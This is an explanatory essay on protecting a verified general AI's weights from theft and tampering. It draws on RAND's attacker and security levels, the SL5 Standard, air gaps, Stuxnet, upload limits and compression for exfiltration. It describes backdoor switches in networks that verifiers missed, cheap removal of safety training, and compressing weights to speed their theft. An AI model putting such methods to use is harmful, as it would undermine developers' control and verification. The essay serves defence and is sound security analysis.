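# Protecting a Newly Built, Verified General AI from Theft, Intrusion and Compromised Hardware

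## What has to be protected, and what verification does not cover

AI model security is the part of computer security that protects trained AI systems. It aims to keep outsiders and dishonest insiders from stealing a system, altering it, shutting it down or using it in ways its owner has not allowed. It is a different field from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its developers intend, and success in one does not guarantee success in the other.

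A developer that has succeeded at alignment has a general AI, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and good evidence, from tests or mathematical proof, that it behaves as intended. We call such a system a *verified AI*. Rival companies, criminals and foreign intelligence services would still want it, and an enemy who could not get it might try to destroy it instead.

### The model as a file

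Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called its *weights*. During *training*, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network does well on a huge body of examples. During *inference*, when the finished model is in use, the weights stay fixed and a computer combines them with a user's input to produce an answer. Both jobs run on *accelerators*, chips designed for this kind of arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs).

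Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training, which is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only two more things to use the model. They need computing power for inference, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together, which they may be able to work out from the weights.

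All this fits in a fairly ordinary file. One trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, and a portable hard drive can hold several. *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, or 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Moonshot AI gave that file away in July 2026, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that anyone may download it, modify it and run it on their own machines. Someone who stole a model's weights could also modify and run them, but without a licence.

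Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so a developer can't detect a theft by inspecting them. The only evidence, if there is any, is in the records of the surrounding computers and networks, and a competent intruder will try to erase those. The developer also can't take the copy back. RAND counts one case, and perhaps two, in which a leading model leaked irrecoverably, based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Security specialists call the removal of protected data without permission *exfiltration*.

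The techniques and design know-how behind an AI model are worth stealing, as well as its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique can save a rival a great deal of computing. Know-how is also harder to guard than weights, because it sits in code, chat messages and people's heads, whereas a developer can keep the weights on a few secured servers. But a rival who steals the weights has the finished system the same day and may learn some of the methods that produced it, while one who steals only the know-how must still train and verify a model.

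### What a verification result covers

Verifying a system means checking it against a *specification*, a written statement of what it should do. Verification always shows that particular weights meet a particular specification, provided that the machine and its surroundings behave as assumed. After the developer has finished checking, the weights or the specification can change, or the machine or its surroundings can stop behaving as assumed.

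*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this structure for AI systems in general. A mathematical *world model* describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* supplies a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that holds relative to the world model. If the world model leaves out burglary, the proof does not cover it. Dalrymple and colleagues want to include such threats. One of their examples is an AI that manages a data centre, with protection against break-ins in its specification and cryptographically secured hardware in its world model. That seems the right ambition, but somebody must still establish that the real hardware is secure.

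Proofs of this strength do not yet exist for leading models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes research on mathematically verifiable security boundaries as promising but reports no known demonstration at that scale. A developer today would rely mostly on tests, whose results, like proofs, depend on certain conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same operating conditions. An attacker deliberately changes the conditions. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

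*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) found that the condition about the machine leaves a serious gap. Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic. Real chips keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the precision of the arithmetic and the order of the additions. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0, because $2^{24} + 1$ needs one more binary digit than the format has and rounds back to $2^{24}$. In double precision, the same sum comes to 1.

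The three researchers turned this quirk into a switch. They made an artificial neuron that computes the sum, inserted it into a small network that reads handwritten digits, and connected it so that the network would misread its input whenever the machine had the wrong precision. The network read 98.11% of the test digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Other versions of the switch reacted to the order of the additions. One of these depended on how many images the computer processed at a time. On a GPU running PyTorch, its accuracy was 0.11% for single images and 98.11% for batches of ten. Szász and colleagues then ran eight verification programs on the sabotaged networks. All eight missed the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches, although that order switch never activated in any of the environments the researchers tried.

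These were small image classifiers, and somebody had to plant the switch before verification, knowing something about the machines the network would later run on. Even so, the developer of a verified AI has to verify the calculation as the real machines carry it out, with their precision and order of operations, and then make sure nobody changes the machines. Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that can check the calculation this way, and they expect that doing so would take prohibitive resources without strong assumptions about the machine.

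Even if the developer verifies the AI, a thief who copies the weights can retrain the copy, and the proof does not cover the changed weights. Retraining can be very cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing power. Safeguards outside the weights, such as a second model that screens requests, offer even less protection, because whoever runs the copy can leave them off. Researchers are looking for training methods that would make removing safeguards cost nearly as much as training a new model, and perhaps good behaviour would be harder to remove from a verified AI than it was from Llama 2. A prudent developer will not rely on either, because a thief with a copy can make unlimited attempts with nobody watching.

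An intruder who can write to the file can change the model's behaviour without stealing a copy, by altering some of the weights in place. A *hardware Trojan*, a hidden malicious change to a chip or circuit board, could leak the weights or corrupt the arithmetic while the stored numbers remain exactly those that the developer verified. A malicious operator has the easiest task, because someone with legitimate control of the system can feed it false information or use it for a purpose that the specification does not rule out, and the AI will still perform as the proof predicts.

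### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort such losses by whether the owner loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Information security*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual definitions. *Confidentiality* means preserving limits on who may access information. *Integrity* means guarding against improper modification or destruction. *Availability* means timely and reliable access for those entitled to it.

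A developer loses confidentiality when a rival obtains a copy of the weights. A loss of integrity is easier to overlook. For example, an intruder might change the weights so that the AI, when reviewing software, misses the flaws the intruder plans to exploit. An attacker could also take away availability by disabling the accelerators when the developer needs the AI's help against another attack.

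Most of the literature on protecting AI models is about confidentiality. RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, though it acknowledges that integrity and availability also matter. For a verified AI that people depend on, integrity may matter more than confidentiality, because a developer still has a working AI after a theft but could unknowingly trust one that an enemy has altered. Protecting confidentiality can also reduce availability. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, which gives thieves fewer targets but makes it easier for an attacker to disable every copy.

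### The chain of trust

Every program depends on layers beneath it. The application that runs an AI model relies on an operating system, which allocates memory and controls access to files. The operating system relies on firmware, which NIST describes as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in the device when the power is off. Firmware relies on chips, which other companies usually make.

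A flaw low in this chain defeats the defences above it. Suppose, for example, that a program computes a digital fingerprint of the weight file each morning and compares it with the fingerprint of the verified version. The program relies on the operating system to read the file from disk. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore give the original weights to the checking program and altered ones to the accelerators, and the fingerprint will still match. Moving the check into the operating system leaves it open to the same attack by someone who controls the firmware, and so on down to the chip.

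A single computer may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers that run their own firmware, according to the NIST draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017). Storage devices, network controllers and GPUs are among the parts with highly privileged firmware. An attacker who gets malicious code into that firmware can steal data and keep lasting access to the machine, or damage the firmware so badly that the machine never starts again.

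Even mathematically verified software depends on things its proofs do not cover. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart, and its developers have machine-checked proofs that it behaves exactly as its specification requires. These proofs rule out whole classes of common programming errors, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists their conditions and limits. The hardware must work correctly, and nobody may have tampered with it. The current proof does not cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the mathematical model, so it does not rule out leaks through timing. The seL4 developers rightly regard such a list as a strength, because it replaces many thousands of lines of suspect code with a few definite things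 to check. Somebody still has to check them, though, and some are facts about physical objects that no proof can establish.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) proposes research on chains of verification that start at the hardware and work upward. For now, a developer has at best some verified links in such a chain and has to trust suppliers for the rest.

### Is the effort worth its price?

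Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) that developing general AI safely would take an extraordinary effort in information security. Ladish worked on security at the AI company Anthropic and Heim on AI governance. They believed such systems could cause human extinction, so anyone building one should proceed with extreme care. Competition makes that harder, and less careful groups can take a short cut by breaking into a careful developer or one of its suppliers and stealing what they find. Better security blocks this short cut and, in their view, should also ease the competitive pressure on developers.

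They chose the word "extraordinary" for several reasons. Modern AI systems have a great many points open to attack. The paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, had 31 authors, each of whom needed a laptop and some access to the models, and the core of the Linux operating system runs to more than 20 million lines of code. States are likely to be among the attackers. The security record is poor even for projects with obviously high stakes, such as the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Unsophisticated attacks can also do damage. In 2020 intruders, probably teenagers, took over prominent Twitter accounts after manipulating a few employees into giving up their credentials.

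Readers disputed the essay in its comments. One, with experience at two large technology companies, described what truly secure infrastructure would require. The developer would design, manufacture and operate its own hardware and run formally verified software written in-house. No individual would have full control of any machine, and every change would need approval from more people than there would be spies in the worst case. The commenter doubted that anyone could meet this standard against hostile states, and added that security takes money and time, and that the delay lets builders of unaligned AI pull ahead.

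The objection depends on how much security delays a developer and on how well it works, and a rough calculation separates the two. Suppose a careful developer is $L$ months ahead of a careless rival, and a theft would wipe out the lead. With weak security the chance of theft is $p$, and the expected lead is $(1-p)L$. Strong security takes $d$ months and lowers the chance to $q$, for an expected lead of $(1-q)(L-d)$. If the lead is twelve months, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.2$ (numbers chosen only for illustration), strong security increases the expected lead as long as the delay is below four and a half months. If it barely works against a state, and $q$ stays at 0.5, any delay reduces the expected lead. The objection therefore depends mainly on pessimism about stopping states, and someone who thinks that strong defences can succeed has much less reason to fear the delay.

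Another commenter agreed that defending against states is extremely hard but thought it mattered little, because only a small share of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. That may be true of ideas, many of which researchers publish anyway. But the argument is weak for a finished model, because a thief gets the product of all the research at once. The same commenter conceded that misaligned AIs, at least, should not leak.

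Once a developer has built a verified AI, security can delay only its use, though a long delay while defences are finished would still give careless rivals time to catch up. The value of $q$ depends above all on who the thief is. Measures that stop a criminal gang may hardly slow an intelligence service, which is why RAND grades a developer's defences on a five-step scale according to the attackers they can be expected to stop.

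## Choosing which attacker to plan for, and starting in time

Protecting a verified AI from criminals mostly takes good ordinary security, but protecting it from a foreign intelligence service may require a different building, different chips and staff chosen differently. Some of these changes take years to arrange, so a developer has to decide which attackers to plan for long before the AI is built.

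### Five grades of attacker

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at AI companies, and with their help sorted attacks into five grades of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5. Attackers at each grade can do everything that attackers at lower grades can.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to | Methods likely to work (of 38) |
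|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | 0 |
| OC2 | Professional after easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | 2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million | 13 |
| OC4 | State agency, routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million | 18 |
| OC5 | Leading state, top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 29 |

The last column shows how many attack methods RAND rates as at least 60% likely to succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic defences.

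OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders, such as senior researchers. An insider has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND groups them because defending against them costs about the same. States have advantages that criminals can't buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications.

The leading states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, each with a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation and expertise years ahead of anything public. A company may be able to stop an intelligence service's routine operations and still be breached by the same service when the company is its top priority.

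### Thirty-eight ways to the weights

RAND listed 38 methods of attack, or *vectors*, for stealing weights and grouped them into nine categories. It included a vector if there was evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who discussed it called it new but likely, or if several experts described cases that had never become public. The table below gives one example from each category, with its ratings.

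| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a *zero-day*, a software flaw its maker has not yet fixed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access controls (4) | A deliberate back door in a security product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
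| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | *Distillation*, training a new model on the outputs of the old one | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Getting into a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Tampering with services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
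| Human intelligence (5) | Placing a spy among job applicants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A rating of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. Each rating is for one operation against one average technology company with SL1 defences. If a vector is a way of defeating a particular safeguard, the experts assumed that the company had that safeguard. "Success" means a useful step towards the weights, and a complete theft may take several such steps. The column of fives under OC5 therefore does not show how likely a state would be to succeed against strong defences.

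A low rating also understates the overall risk, because attackers can try more than once. If a vector works 30% of the time (a rating of 2), the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%.

All these ratings are expert judgement. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts saw tentative ratings and discussed them in workshops before RAND finalized them, which tends to bring opinions together whether or not they are right. They mostly agreed about hacking and about OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about physical attacks, supply chains, spies and states, so the ratings are least reliable for the attackers that would most threaten a verified AI.

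If the ratings are wrong, they are probably too low. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also reuse their tools, so an additional attack costs much less than its development price suggests. RAND mostly assumed the attacker was a foreign state working in secret, and a developer whose own government might turn on it has a harder problem.

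The ratings also date from 2024. In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described how someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the core of the Linux operating system. AI has improved a lot since then, so a rating of 2 for a lone professional looking for zero-days is almost certainly out of date.

### What the five levels promise

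RAND's five security levels match the five grades. An SL1 system should stop OC1 attackers, an SL2 system should stop most OC2 attackers, and so on. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

SL1 consists of basics that many companies already have, such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates. At SL2 the developer keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them in transit and has outsiders test its defences. SL2 does not guarantee protection against dishonest employees, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

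SL3 covers employees. The developer reduces the number of people with access to the weights, lets them use the weights only through software that hinders copying, and sets up two independent layers of security. SL4 is meant to stop the routine operations of intelligence services. It has four layers, and at critical points the developer uses hardware, not software alone, to enforce important limits such as how fast data can leave. SL5 has eight layers, and the developer keeps all weights not in production use on a completely isolated network.

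If layers of defense are independent and an attacker has an even chance of beating each one, two layers let through one attack in 4, four layers one in 16, and eight layers one in 256. In practice, layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who controls several of them or a supplier whose product is in all of them.

RAND put each protective measure in the lowest level whose attacker has a rating above 1 for the relevant vector. This rule is sensible, but a rating of 1 can still mean a nearly one-in-five chance that an attack succeeds. Nine vectors (eight in RAND's text) are rated 1 for all attackers up to OC3 and higher for states. They include armed break-ins, spies among job applicants, and side-channel attacks, which pick up secrets from unintended leaks such as radio emissions. Under RAND's rule, a company that plans for SL3 has little reason to prepare for any of these.

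RAND also promises less for SL5 than for the lower levels. It says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being, and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic are now at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

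RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before spending on the next, because a thief needs only one way in. Spending more on fixing software flaws, for example, won't stop a bribed engineer. But if a company has to climb several levels in a few years, RAND advises it to start immediately on the higher-level measures that take longest.

The levels apply only to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since drawn up a parallel scheme for the research know-how behind a model, with 44 vectors and five levels.

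### What ordinary data-centre standards leave out

RAND describes its lists of measures as a starting point, not a complete standard. Companies usually rely on published standards that an auditor can check them against. Many such standards exist for data centres, but they predate data centres holding models valuable enough to attract a state's attention.

Guo and Tomlinson (2026) found a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices for securing AI data centres. Their report, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, is a draft NIST publication (SP 800-239) released for comment in July 2026. They compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that the older guidance misses. One is scale, because some hardware in the largest installations fails every day, and sometimes every hour, which makes it harder to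 monitor the system and spot anomalies as they happen.

The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson discuss threats from suppliers and insiders, but they leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including NIST's general catalogues and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a data centre that has one owner and trains leading models. It identifies six gaps:

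- **Traffic.** Ordinary standards concentrate on data entering and leaving the building. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data flow between the machines inside, where there are often no points at which to inspect it.
- **Management systems.** The controllers that start, update and repair machines remotely can spread a single break-in across the whole cluster.
- **Hardware and suppliers.** Many more components run their own firmware, and there are so few suppliers that buyers have little bargaining power.
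- **Checkpoints.** During training, a developer regularly saves the model so that a failure doesn't ruin the run. Each saved file is also a portable copy of the model, and existing standards don't protect it well enough.
- **Detection and response.** Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the flow of data, and shutting down a suspect machine wastes expensive computing time.
- **Physical leaks.** Outside classified settings, standards rarely demand enough protection against eavesdropping on radio emissions.

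The old standards work well in the settings they were written for, and the foundation recommends adding to them instead of starting again. Its analysis stops at training. A verified AI in daily use also performs inference for many people, and the foundation expects that including this will make the problem more complicated.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, applies the same approach to the most capable attackers. The task force is a non-profit group founded in March 2025, and its technical work involves about a hundred people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. Version 0.1 of the standard, a preliminary draft, came out in March 2026.

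The draft plans for RAND's OC5 attacker, a team of about 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. Its main use case is an AI company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would get the most value from a model by using it internally to speed up its own research, and rival states would have strong reasons to steal the model or to stop anyone else having it. The developer of a verified general AI is in the same position, so it should plan for OC5 too. The draft suits this developer better than RAND's study in one respect, because it aims to protect the model's integrity and availability as well as its confidentiality.

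The draft is an *overlay*, a set of additions to an existing standard. That standard is NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. Many of its entries have blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, one entry calls for access vestibules, pairs of interlocking doors that stop an intruder from following an employee inside, at locations the organisation chooses. The overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the zones that hold protected information. A company that already follows the catalogue can quickly see what SL5 adds, including an air gap, the absence of any connection between the protected network and the outside.

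Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. They separate preparing for SL5 from activating it because SL5 makes research slower and more expensive, which no company wants before it's necessary. Version 0.1 therefore contains only measures that need years of preparation, and leaves most of the other controls to later versions.

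Nobody knows yet whether suitable chips will be available in time, or whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether such a certificate provides meaningful assurance.

### Why the preparations take years

Thiergart and colleagues borrow their rules for buildings from the US intelligence agencies. The walls, floor and ceiling of a protected zone must form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Pipes, cables and air ducts must not weaken that barrier, and the shielding against radio leaks should be part of the original construction as far as possible. Fences and guarded outer areas affect the choice of site. Most of this would be very hard to add to an ordinary hall that a company has already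 filled with accelerators.

Chip security has to be planned even earlier. A maker has to include security features before *tapeout*, when it sends the finished design to the factory. A customer who wants memory that the host computer can't read, for example, has to ask while engineers are still planning the chip. After that, the customer must wait for another generation of chips, and may not get the feature even then because there are so few suppliers.

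Staff vetting looks quicker, but the company controls only part of it. Private investigators can use only records they can lawfully access. More thorough vetting may require classified contracts, an agreement to share information with the government, or a new law. Thiergart considers the existing US clearance process too slow for AI companies, where many technical staff are not US citizens, and wants a new system.

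Guo and Tomlinson left some subjects to separate work, including buildings, suppliers and personnel. A developer who waits for NIST's full guidance may get advice last on the items that take longest.

### A sample timeline

Suppose that a secure building takes 33 months from choosing the site to final inspection, that suitable chips take 36 months from the first agreement with the maker to delivery, and that setting up a vetting programme and putting the staff through it takes 21 months. These durations are invented for illustration. Activation then takes six months, the Task Force's target. The first three jobs can run side by side, so the total is

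$$\max(33, 36, 21) + 6 = 42 \text{ months.}$$

The next table shows when each job ends if the developer starts on the day the AI is finished (month 0) or 42 months earlier.

| Job | Duration in months | Ends, if begun at month 0 | Ends, if begun at month −42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure building | 33 | 33 | −9 |
| Suitable chips | 36 | 36 | −6 |
| Vetted staff | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Activation | 6 | 42 | 0 |

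The developer that starts late has only weaker defences to protect its finished AI for three and a half years. Spending more helps little unless it speeds up the slowest job. Vetting staff twice as fast saves no time, and getting the chips six months sooner saves only three months, because the building then becomes the slowest job.

The preparations have to be finished before month 0, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as training has produced a capable model, even if verification isn't complete. If the last part of training and the verification together take nine months, the preparations have to begin 51 months before the AI is ready. Moving into a secure building later does not recover a stolen copy, and an intruder who is already inside may move with the developer. RAND notes that most advanced state-backed intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

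The developer also doesn't know when month 0 will be. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. If a developer finished such a system at the end of 2028, the 42-month plan should have started in mid-2025. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the effort was "probably about three years late".

A developer that starts late may still have an option. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes small government-backed pilot sites that could run a finished model but not train one from scratch. The sites would test the technology, and in an emergency they could take in a model whose developer realised only after training how much protection it needed. Such a site needs far fewer chips than a full training centre, but someone would still have to build it beforehand.

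### Could any defence hold against a state's top priority?

Some of RAND's experts thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, preparing for such an operation wastes years and money.

A definite target makes their case easier to judge. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance that a state's top-priority operation will fail to get the weights within two years. If the risk is the same every month, the monthly chance of theft $h$ must satisfy $(1-h)^{24} \ge 0.8$, so it can't exceed about 0.9%. The attacker has a thousand specialists and has to succeed only once. The developer also can't keep the weights locked in a vault, because it wants to use them. Any published list of attack vectors is likely to lack methods that intelligence services have kept secret, as RAND itself admits.

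A sceptic can add that companies told to disconnect their networks from the outside world and give up untrusted suppliers will refuse, then install something weaker and call it equivalent. This seems to me the more damaging half of the objection, because it does not depend on what spies can do.

 The measures that RAND's experts disputed most at SL4 and SL5 were the ones that would cost the most in productivity and collaboration.

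Nevo, a co-author of RAND's study, agrees that companies won't do this unaided. They bear only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or sabotages their models, and whoever spends heavily on security first falls behind competitors who don't. Nevo therefore wants the US government to lead a "sprint" of two to three years. It would begin with a feasibility study, move to the pilot sites and end with full-scale secure data centres, which the government would own and run with private firms, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise treats the security of leading AI companies as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

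Nevo's plan partly addresses the worry about weak substitutes by having US intelligence and military cyber units attack the most important AI systems every three months, using real zero-days, physical break-ins and deception of staff. The owners would have to fix whatever weaknesses the units found. A company couldn't pass such a test with paperwork, but passing wouldn't prove that the system could withstand a foreign service using different methods.

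Defences that miss the two-year target can still be worth having. If the monthly chance of theft is 5%, the weights have a 29% chance of going unstolen for two years, but a 74% chance of going unstolen for six months. At 30% a month, the six-month chance falls to 12%. Six months of security could matter a great deal to a careful developer with a short lead over careless rivals. Stronger defences also stop the many attackers below OC5, and they force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations where a routine one would otherwise have been enough.

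The sceptics are probably right that nobody can promise to keep a verified AI out of a determined state's hands for years. This is a reason to prepare for a theft as well as try to prevent one, but it does little to justify leaving the weights where a criminal gang could take them. The prediction that companies will refuse the necessary measures is easier to check. One of the first tests will be the air gap, which comes early in the SL5 Standard and interferes with almost everyone's work.

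## Isolating the network and limiting what can leave

Staff at an AI company normally reach its models over a network that also connects to the internet, so a remote intruder can try the same route. To remove that route, the SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes an isolated network for everyone who works on the company's most valuable models, with a smaller and stricter area inside it for the weights.

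### The SL5 network from the outside in

The outer network is air-gapped, with no cable or radio link to the outside. A company can spread it over several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, but every site has to meet the draft's building rules. Nobody may use a wireless device, camera or microphone in the protected zones.

Data travelling between sites crosses ground that the company doesn't control, so it passes through at least two encryptors in a row, each certified to level 3 of the US government's standard for such devices. The encryptors come from different suppliers, so if one has a flaw or back door, the other still protects the data. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even this would protect a long-distance link from a leading state.

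The outer network contains one or more *weight enclaves*, the only places where unencrypted weights may be used. Training, inference and research on the model's inner workings happen there because they need the weights. An enclave runs only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so researchers can't write and run code on the spot. They can still experiment quickly in the outer network, where AI models may also write and run experiments on confined machines.

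Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network link may join two enclaves directly, so people have to carry weights between them on encrypted disks. Any cable carrying enclave traffic out of the protected zone runs through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted.

An enclave has a supervised connection to the outer network so that questions can go in and answers can come out. Hardware limits how fast data can leave through this connection.

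The outer network also needs supplies such as software updates and new training data. These arrive in a physically separate staging area, where automatic tools screen them for malicious content, including text written to mislead an AI. People then review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known screening tool is reliable against a sophisticated attacker.

### How air gaps fail

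People who run an isolated network still carry things into it. They bring updates on USB sticks, and technicians plug in laptops to diagnose faults. An attacker who infects the stick or the laptop beforehand doesn't need a network connection to get in.

The best-known attack on an isolated network is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection. Stuxnet spread on USB sticks, through a zero-day flaw in Windows that ran the program as soon as somebody viewed the stick's contents, and in the project files that engineers use to program industrial controllers. The security company Symantec traced the infections to five organisations in Iran, and an employee or contractor probably carried the program into the plant from one of them. Stuxnet then changed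 the speed of the centrifuges until many broke, while the operators saw recorded readings from normal running.

Stuxnet did all this without sending anything out, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped it. A similar program in a weight enclave could alter the AI's weights and return the original file whenever the developer checked them. The rule about signed code would help only while the signing keys are safe. Some of Stuxnet's components had valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

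The SL5 design also keeps some of the physical traffic that makes air gaps leak. Large transfers between enclaves go by disk. Technicians and spare parts keep coming in because some hardware fails every day at the largest AI installations, as Guo and Tomlinson noted. Nevo lists digital access to air-gapped networks as an attack vector. An air gap keeps out most attackers, but a developer planning for the strongest has to assume that one of them will get in.

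### A limit on what can leave

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out, and they are much larger than most things worth stealing. A terabyte is eight trillion bits. The time to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

| Outbound limit | 1 terabyte | The same weights, compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
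| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days |

These times assume that the thief gets the whole connection. In practice the developer's own traffic uses some of it, and a thief who took all of it would soon attract attention.

A limit on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the intruder. A developer only has to make sure that one fairly simple device counts bits correctly and can't be bypassed, rather than find every flaw in thousands of servers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early detailed case for the idea, proposes a building with a single entrance and an outgoing cable that physically can't carry data quickly. Several independent monitors would count the data passing through, and some would be made by unusual manufacturing processes in case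 ordinary hardware has back doors. Other cables could be *data diodes*, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction, in this case inwards. Guards would search everyone who leaves, since someone could get around the cable limits by carrying out a disk.

Thiergart and colleagues make a hardware limit on outgoing data the last barrier around each weight enclave. Their draft gives no figure for the limit, so the company has to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Their method assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the enclave has to send. Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures already include limits on outgoing data, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

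A limit does almost nothing for research know-how, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

### Shrinking the weights before stealing them

The last column of the table matters because a thief can compress the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how much the weights can be compressed for this purpose in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed model to work immediately and run quickly. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later by retraining.

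The method divides the weights of each layer into small groups, matches each group to the closest entry in a short list of typical patterns, and stores only that entry's position in the list. It then compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds an approximate model and trains it on ordinary text until it works well again.

This reduced each weight in Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits to an average of 1.15. After retraining, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 56.5% for the original. The retraining used a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the number used in the original training. Random weights given the same retraining scored no better than guessing, so the ability came from the compressed weights.

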